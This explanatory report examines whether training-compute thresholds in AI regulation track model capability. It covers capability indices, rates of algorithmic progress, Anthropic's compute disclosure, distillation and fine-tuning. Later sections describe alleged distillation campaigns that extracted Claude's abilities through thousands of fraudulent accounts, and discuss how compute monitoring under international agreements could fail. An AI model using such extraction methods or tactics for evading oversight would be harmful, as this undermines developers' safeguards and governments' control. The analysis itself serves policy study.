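Training compute is not an input to the ECI, so a link between the two is a real finding. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, the gain from ten times the compute works out to about nine ECI points, with a range of roughly seven to eleven. Larger models within a family also score higher, as expected. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 score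 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0.

Models with nearly equal compute can differ in capability by much more than that. The compute figures here are 6ND estimates from the developers' own parameter and token counts.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 |
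| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 116.3 | 108.7–119.3 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 131.0 | 125.3–132.4 |

Phi-4 scored 17 points higher than Llama 2-70B with the same FLOP count, a gap almost as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Some of the difference comes from general progress in methods over the 17 months between the two models. But Phi-4 also scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which came out the same month and used over seven times the compute, although their intervals overlap. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text written by larger models, and Phi-4's FLOP count leaves out the compute that went into those models.

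Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of the variation in performance between models compute explains. They used scores on MMLU-Pro instead of the ECI, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers. These shares are modest given that a model at the 95th percentile of training compute had used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Differences between developers explained another 14–34%, depending on the sample.

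In their estimates, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. But efficiency varied widely, even after they accounted for developer and release date. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile would have got from 41 times as much. That gap is larger than the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds. At equal compute, the more efficient model would score 78% when the other scored 50%.

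The relationship has probably also changed over time. Ho and colleagues found that the best score on their scale rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. On its own this was weak evidence, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of tests on simulated data that had none. Epoch AI has since estimated the acceleration at 90%, and also points to a 40% acceleration in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. In its most recent analysis, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

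An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that a measurement artefact shared by the ECI and METR's measure could explain both accelerations, because people create and choose benchmarks with current models in mind. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, which counts slightly against the idea that reasoning models caused the change, although the fitted date could easily be off by that much. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives a broader reason to expect a change. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute and was a reasonable proxy for capability. Developers now rely much more on other methods, including reasoning training and learning from the outputs of stronger models.

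### Does compute still pick out the strongest models?

The best-known case against relying on compute is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written while she ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expected fixed thresholds to fail, partly because capability depends on much besides training compute, including data quality, model design and what the developer does after pretraining.

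Hooker's most striking evidence is a series of small models that beat much larger ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on the essay, gives several examples. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B. On a public leaderboard of open models, those with fewer than 13 billion parameters consistently matched or beat larger ones. (Cohere had an interest in the comparison, since Aya 23 is its own model.)

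These examples exaggerate the point because they compare parameter counts. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers now train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run, so compute can grow while size stays the same. Falcon 180B, released seven months before Llama 3 8B, has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times the compute.

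Still, a factor of five in the wrong direction is a counterexample that age does not fully explain. Llama 2-70B came out two months before Falcon 180B and used less than a quarter of the compute, yet its ECI is 113.6 against Falcon's 111.7. The margin of error is large enough to call this a tie, but even a tie means that Falcon's extra compute gave it no visible advantage over a model from about the same time.

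Zhang and colleagues tested a later version of Hooker's claim on the same leaderboard and found that whether it holds depends on the subject. They estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the start and end of their data. In competition mathematics, this estimate rose from 3% to 94%, which left larger models little room to do better. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Some of the improvement probably came from training small models on more text, which takes more compute, rather than from better methods.

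Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because they need compute only to separate the leading models of the day from the rest, not to rank every model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a slowly rising threshold would apply only to a handful of the largest developers and avoid wasting effort on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

The main statistical support for this reply comes from Mertens and colleagues, who estimate that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, far more than among models in general. But this figure comes from breaking down the scores of two top models, Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Other leading models are missing from such comparisons altogether. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) leaves out OpenAI's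 o1 because nobody had a compute estimate for it.

Compute did not separate the leading models on the ECI in early 2025. GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 137.6 on its release in February, behind o1 at 142.7. DeepSeek-R1, released in January, scored 139.7. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, or about 4 × 10^24 with post-training, well below the European threshold of 10^25. A rule covering only models above that threshold would have missed R1, which scored three points below the best model in the world.

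The reply works better for developers than for individual models. Epoch AI lists 23 models that set a record for reasoning or non-reasoning models between March 2023 and June 2026, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A high threshold would cover companies like these, which can afford very large training runs and produce most of the strongest models, but it could miss a strong model from another developer.

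### Predicting a particular skill

A regulator worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks needs to know a model's skill in those areas rather than its general capability, but the two are related. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different subjects, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject. So a model that is strong overall is more likely to be strong at something dangerous.

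The correlation between the ECI and its component benchmarks has a median of 0.90, but Epoch AI found one as low as 0.46. Specialised models can score poorly overall while being very good at one thing. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, has an ECI of 95.6, lower than the general-purpose Llama 2-7B. For cyber skills, Epoch AI calculates a separate index that includes tests the general one leaves out.

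Compute tracks individual skills no better. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in results on their six benchmarks, but only one factor rose clearly with pretraining compute. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. A developer could produce a similar jump in a dangerous skill, either deliberately or by training a useful skill that overlaps with it, such as programming.

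A ladder of small models might give a developer earlier warning, since Bhagia and colleagues were able to predict results on individual tasks. Their method would need a good test of the dangerous skill, because they found that noisier tests gave worse predictions. It would also need small models that can do at least some of the test. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores varied too much to be useful. If every small model scores no better than guessing, there is no trend to extend, and the developer has to train the large model to find out what it can do.

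## How fast do better algorithms lower the compute needed?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute, by designing better networks, improving how they organise training and choosing better text to train on. A threshold written into law stays fixed, so the best model that fits under it becomes more capable every year.

Researchers measure the change with a quantity called effective compute:

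E = A(t) × C

C is the training compute a developer used. A(t) is the gain in efficiency since a reference date, when A was 1. If A has reached 5, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model as good as one that would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of the reference date.

Capability depends on E, but a threshold limits only C. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. If methods improve by 3× a year, A will be 27 after three years and the same capability will need only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At 10× a year, A will be 1,000 and the capability will need 10^23 FLOP. The compute needed would fall to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years at the slower rate and in one year at the faster.

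To keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by 3, or by 10, every year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that lowering the threshold doesn't help if developers can train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. It predicts that control through compute will become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train such a model. For comparison, a single H100 data-centre chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to that amount after about eight years at 3× a year, or four years at 10×.

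### Estimating the rate

A developer can measure its own gains by experiment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how the makers of a language model called Beam do it. They train the old version of their method at several sizes and fit a curve for the loss, L = aC^b + c, where b is negative. Then they make a change, train again and calculate how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the new loss. Dividing that by the compute they actually used gives the gain:

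gain = [(L − c)/a]^(1/b) / C

Outsiders can't run these comparisons on other companies' methods, so they have to infer the rate from published models. The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, amounts of training data and losses on standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula like Hoffmann's, but let each parameter and each token of data become more valuable over time:

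L = a/(N·e^(gt))^α + b/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since the reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Because compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. Its estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, so the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction by a factor of 6.3 to 1.8.

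Ho and Besiroglu's team tried about 90 variants of the formula and chose one that predicted held-out models well. The formula wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that this could bias the estimate badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The estimate also leaves out post-training.

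Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper on the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured progress by test scores instead of loss, and its main method gave 6× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, looked only at models that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to those models gave 16× to 60× a year for 2023–2025.

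Trend lines for algorithmic progress often rest on a few models and can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay and worked on the 2024 estimate, thinks the evidence is poor but that several different methods all point to fast progress. In February 2026, Ho's best guess was 10× a year, counting post-training.

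The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Source | What it estimates | Fall in compute per year | Range | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | 2.3× | – | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining, by test scores | 6× | 2–50× | 4.6 × 10^23 |
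| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× | 10^23 |
| MIRI | The most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | – | 4.6 × 10^20 to 2.4 × 10^22 |

The first row converts a total gain of 7.5× over about two and a half years into a yearly rate. That rate is for methods that spread to everyone, and the most efficient developers made much larger gains. Mertens and colleagues also found that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000× over the whole period, or about 40× a year, which is within MIRI's range. The higher figures are more useful to a regulator who wants to know when the first small developer will reach a capability, although some of those gains, like Phi-4's, came from training on the outputs of larger models.

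*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that better algorithms cut the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test by a factor of 3.2 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but it measures the price of running a model, which a developer can also lower by using more compute in training.

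Ho's 80% interval includes rates of both 2× and 50× a year. After three years, the first would lower the compute requirement to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the second to 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Nobody can responsibly set a schedule of falling thresholds years in advance with that much uncertainty.

### Gains that depend on scale

If Ho's best guess of 10× a year is right, the methods behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

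Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They started with a small, modern Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. They undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped, so that together with the original switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, they gave a gain of 7.9× rather than the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for untested improvements brought the total to about 76×, compared with the 22,000× implied by the 2024 paper's rate for the same period.

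Most of the gap seems to come from improvements that help more in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's description of an early version of the paper, a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM when trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352× gain. They attribute another 3.7× to Hoffmann's finding that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, a change that also matters more in larger runs. Everything else they counted contributes only 2.6×, and together the gains multiply to about 3,360×. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20×.

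These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budgets in question. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Still, the 2024 data can't rule out scale dependence, because versions of that formula in which the benefit of scale changed over time fitted almost as well as the one the researchers chose.

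If gains depend on scale, A is a function of compute as well as time:

E = A(t, C) × C

This makes a threshold more effective than the simple formula implies, because a developer who stays below it gains less from each new method. Suppose efficiency gains at the scale of today's thresholds grew with compute as they did in the small experiments. A developer with a tenth of the compute would then see a gain about 2.6 times smaller. That handicap is real but not large compared with yearly progress of 3× or 10×. It is much greater for a hobbyist or a university group, whose runs may be a million times smaller, but a company training just under 10^25 FLOP already works at a scale where new methods are effective.

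Scale dependence could also slow the discovery of better methods. An algorithm that works only in large runs can look useless in small ones, so researchers who can't do large runs may never find out that it works. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to think that progress made while compute budgets were growing may be a poor guide to progress under a long-term limit. Past research favoured large runs because companies kept building bigger clusters. Under a limit, researchers might concentrate on getting more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

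It is also unclear how many of today's improvements give gains that depend on scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studies several that do. The best was 1.55 times as efficient as a standard Transformer at 10^20 FLOP. But the paper notes that most known improvements give roughly the same gain at every scale.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale dependence matters little over a single year. In the essay's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the gain looks like a bit more than 3×. To see how much of this depends on the larger run, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP.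 If matching that model with the 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

A regulator needs the second calculation because it measures how much more a developer can do with the same compute. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish these figures. Without them, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of a reported gain a developer just below a threshold could get.

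Better data may explain much of the rest of the million-fold puzzle. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 essay, compares progress in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent open model, with progress in public training data. In 2019 the standard open dataset was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 open datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers used trained classifiers to pick the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han warn against naively concluding from their results that work on model design hardly mattered.

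A compute threshold probably limits gains from better data less effectively than gains from scale, because anyone can download a well-filtered public dataset and use it in a run of any size. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that work only in larger runs.

### Who reaches a new capability first

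Falling compute requirements are usually an argument against thresholds, but Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) show in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that they can also be an argument for one. Any gain in efficiency lets more people afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect) and lets everyone, including the biggest spender, train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect).

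They illustrate this with a large AI company, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets. At first, none of them can train a model with some dangerous capability. As methods improve, the large company becomes able to do so first, then the medium-sized company and finally the individual. By then the large company has developed further capabilities that nobody else has. In practice, its lead may be even greater, because the largest developers have increased their budgets fastest and keep many of their best methods secret.

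Compute thresholds still have an important use if new dangers appear first in the models of the biggest spenders. A rule covering only those developers can then give governments early warning, so that they can require tests, learn what the new models can do and prepare defences before the capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

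A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up with the leader's current model in about four years if algorithmic efficiency improved by 3× a year, and in two years if it improved by 10× a year. Falling chip prices would shorten the wait by letting the developer buy more compute with the same money. The wait would be longer if the efficiency improvements mainly helped large training runs.

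Even on this argument, a threshold can't keep an old capability out of reach, because the rule no longer covers a dangerous model once smaller developers can train it below the threshold. The leader's better models then help only if they are useful for defence. They may well be in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, because even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

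Early warning can also fail. In some fields performance reaches a ceiling, and smaller developers can then catch up with the leaders. Some dangerous capabilities may also appear first in specialised models that need little compute. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which took only about 10^20 FLOP to train.

Their argument also concerns whichever developers spend the most at the time, and doesn't by itself justify any particular number of FLOP. A fixed threshold identifies those developers only if their best models keep using more compute than the threshold.

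### Anthropic's disclosure

In 2026 it became clear that leading AI developers do not always use more than 10^26 FLOP to train their best models. On 4 December Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less.

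The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish said compute is a worse guide to progress at the frontier than people expect, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. As AI systems take over more of the research into algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still considers compute an important basis for AI development. On this view, though, regulators should also look at what models can do and how much they accelerate research, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

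AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure was a competitive disadvantage. It also contradicted many people's expectations, which came partly from Anthropic itself. In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projected that about 30 more would follow if trends continued.

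Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a tenth of the compute that past trends would suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute used for the largest models at about 5× a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so three years of growth at that rate would take the largest runs past 10^27 FLOP.

McCandlish's disclosure gave no figures for individual models and didn't say which ones fell below 10^26 FLOP. Without those figures, and comparable ones for earlier models, outsiders can't calculate how fast Anthropic's methods improved. It is also unclear whether the totals include compute that went into other models used to generate training data. They do include post-training, according to a clarification McCandlish posted on Twitter, which is cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.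 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on the same day, gives Anthropic's record of falling pretraining loss, but outsiders can't work out from loss alone how much compute each model took.

Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have needed more than 10^26 FLOP. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, pointed out that McCandlish had said "most" models. That is consistent with higher totals for these two, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5 too. In an earlier post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Nesov had guessed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for what was probably Mythos 5.

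Outside guesses like this deserve little confidence, as Nesov's own revision shows. Before the disclosure, Nesov thought Anthropic had trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. To fit the new information, Nesov now assumes that Anthropic used about half as much hardware and a more precise number format, which reduces the number of operations a chip can do per second. These two changes cut the estimate by a factor of about four, from above the 10^26 threshold to below it.

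The commenter backslashN thought the disclosure looked like bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. That assumption may soon fail if frontier models need less compute than Plan A's authors thought. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A allows for, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

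Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since then are three times as efficient. Training an equally capable model would still take 10^26 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could do in about ten months at 40% utilisation. Another threefold gain would cut the time to just over three months.

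## Can a model inherit capability without the compute?

A developer can avoid most of the training compute by starting from what a larger run has already produced. The developer can fine-tune an existing model or use distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Either way, the large run happened earlier, often at another company, and the new run can be very small.

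### Learning from a teacher

Ordinary pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the token that came next in the text, such as "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". A teacher model instead gives the student a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 9% and Melbourne 1%, so the student can also learn which wrong answers are more plausible.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for one token as

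L = −τ² Σ_a σ_a(z_T/τ) · log σ_a(z_S/τ)

Here z_T and z_S are the raw scores, called logits, that the teacher and the student give to each token a. The function σ turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

The temperature τ controls how much the unlikely tokens matter. At τ = 1 the teacher's probabilities are unchanged. At τ = 2 the 90%, 9% and 1% in the example become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the student learns more from the ranking of the wrong answers. The τ² factor keeps the training corrections about the same size when the temperature changes. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1.

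This method needs the teacher's logits. A developer has them for its own models and can compute them for any open-weight model, but companies that sell access to a model mostly return only text. Distillation also works with text alone. The teacher writes answers, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. The student doesn't get the teacher's probabilities, but the developer can choose the questions and throw away bad answers. Epoch AI calls the text-only method synthetic data generation and uses "distillation" only for the method with logits. AI companies commonly use "distillation" for both.

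### Who pays for the compute

Distillation uses compute in three places. With the usual approximations, the total is

C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The first term is the student's training. The second is the teacher's work in making a prediction for each of the student's training tokens, which needs only a forward pass. The third is the teacher's own training.

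Suppose the teacher is Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the student has 8 billion parameters and trains on a trillion tokens.

| Use of compute | Calculation | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 97.8% |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion | 8.1 × 10^23 | 2.1% |
| Training the student | 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 0.1% |

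Training the student takes about 1/200 of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the whole process uses almost four times the threshold. Just running the teacher takes 17 times as much compute as training the student, because every token has to pass through a network 50 times as large.

To work out when distillation saves a developer money, Busbridge and colleagues multiply each of the two teacher terms by 1 if the developer has to pay for that step, or by 0 if the teacher already exists or its predictions are on file. A regulator deciding what to count also has to choose 1 or 0 for each term, and in this example the choice changes the total by a factor of about 800.

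"Distillation Scaling Laws" reports experiments on teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens, and fits a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. When the teacher's training compute was not counted, distillation beat ordinary training for students with little data or compute, and ordinary training caught up once the student had enough of either. When the teacher's training compute was counted, the best distilled student was always worse than a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way.

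Distillation therefore lets a student model benefit from compute already used to train its teacher, but it is inefficient if the teacher has to be trained just to make one student. This supports the case for compute thresholds, at least in principle. However, the experiments measured loss on ordinary English web text, while most of the interest in distillation since 2025 has been in skills such as reasoning and programming.

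The same experiments showed a limit on what a small student can absorb. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student, because the teacher's predictions became too hard for the student to match. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. It depends on both the student's size and how well it can learn, so a developer can raise the limit with a larger student or a longer run.

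### How much do students keep?

DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, is the classic example of a model inheriting capability from a larger one. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. The compute figure may be too low because it may be based on RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor to BERT. The DistilBERT paper compares DistilBERT's 720 GPU-hours with RoBERTa's roughly 24,600, which is also a ratio of 3%. DistilBERT also had a head start because its developers copied half of BERT's layers into it before training.

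The best-known modern case dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 together with six smaller students. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions written by R1 or an earlier version of it, and fine-tuned existing open-weight models on them. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
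|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student based on Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student based on Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student based on Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student based on Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored about seven to nine points below its teacher, R1, on each test. The 7-billion-parameter student trailed by more but still matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then less than a year old. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model with a long course of reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0 in competition mathematics, 26 points below the student of the same size trained on R1's solutions.

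These students only partly show that a model can inherit capability without the compute, although people often cite them as proof. The distillation step itself took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. But Alibaba had already trained that model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as the whole of R1. The 7-billion-parameter student is the better example, since its base took only around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of R1's total.

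All three tests are close to what the students were trained on, and results are worse on unfamiliar tasks. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT. But on tasks that the imitation data barely covered, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT. Fine-tuning had taught them the style and confidence of ChatGPT's answers much more than the knowledge behind them.

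That experiment used far less data than DeepSeek did, so it probably understates what a determined developer can now achieve. But the results are still uneven. Phi-4 was trained partly on text from GPT-4o, and according to Microsoft's technical report it beat GPT-4o on GPQA, by 56.1 to 50.6, and on a set of competition mathematics problems, by 80.4 to 74.6. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o 39.4. A student model can surpass its teacher at a skill its developer has focused on and still do very badly on things the training text left out. A student is therefore unlikely to acquire a dangerous skill in full by accident, but a developer who wants to transfer one can choose the teacher's questions to target it.

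### Copying Claude

The largest publicly described campaigns appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of extracting abilities from its Claude models. It counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reported these as allegations. Anthropic competes with all three companies and advocates export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how people interpret the episode.

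The prompts focused on programming, tool use and multi-step reasoning, which Anthropic regards as Claude's most distinctive strengths. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces the same kind of training text that R1 generated for its student models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

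Anthropic did not publish any measure of how much ability the three companies gained, but the compute involved can be roughly estimated. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on that text once would take about 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which 100 H100 chips could do in about a day and a half. Every compute threshold in force or under discussion is far higher than that.

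Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for controlling chips, because extraction on this scale needs advanced hardware. This argument is hard to accept if the companies only imitated Claude's text, since that would take a training run of a day and a half. It is more convincing for other uses. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers during reinforcement learning, and distillers can also have a teacher model write tens of thousands of practice tasks. In both cases the student model still has to practise, which can take a great deal of compute, and it has to start from a good base model.

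### Training someone else's weights

Fine-tuning an open-weight model needs no teacher model, because the abilities are already in the weights. Pretraining on a large part of the internet teaches a model to continue a text as a novelist, a schoolchild or an engineer might. Fine-tuning on one kind of text makes that kind of continuation more likely, and takes much less data than learning the subject from scratch. It can also make an ability the model already has more reliable.

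A budget of 1% of the original compute is generous for this purpose. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, that is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train it on 156 billion tokens, or roughly a million books.

In 2022, Google gave its PaLM models extra training on mathematical and scientific text to produce Minerva. The largest PaLM had 540 billion parameters and had trained on 780 billion tokens. Training it on another 26 billion tokens, or 3.3% more, raised its score on competition mathematics problems from 8.8% to 33.6%. Going from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to the 540-billion one, with nearly nine times the compute, had raised the score only from 4.4% to 8.8%. Anyone with PaLM's weights and the text could have done the same fine-tuning.

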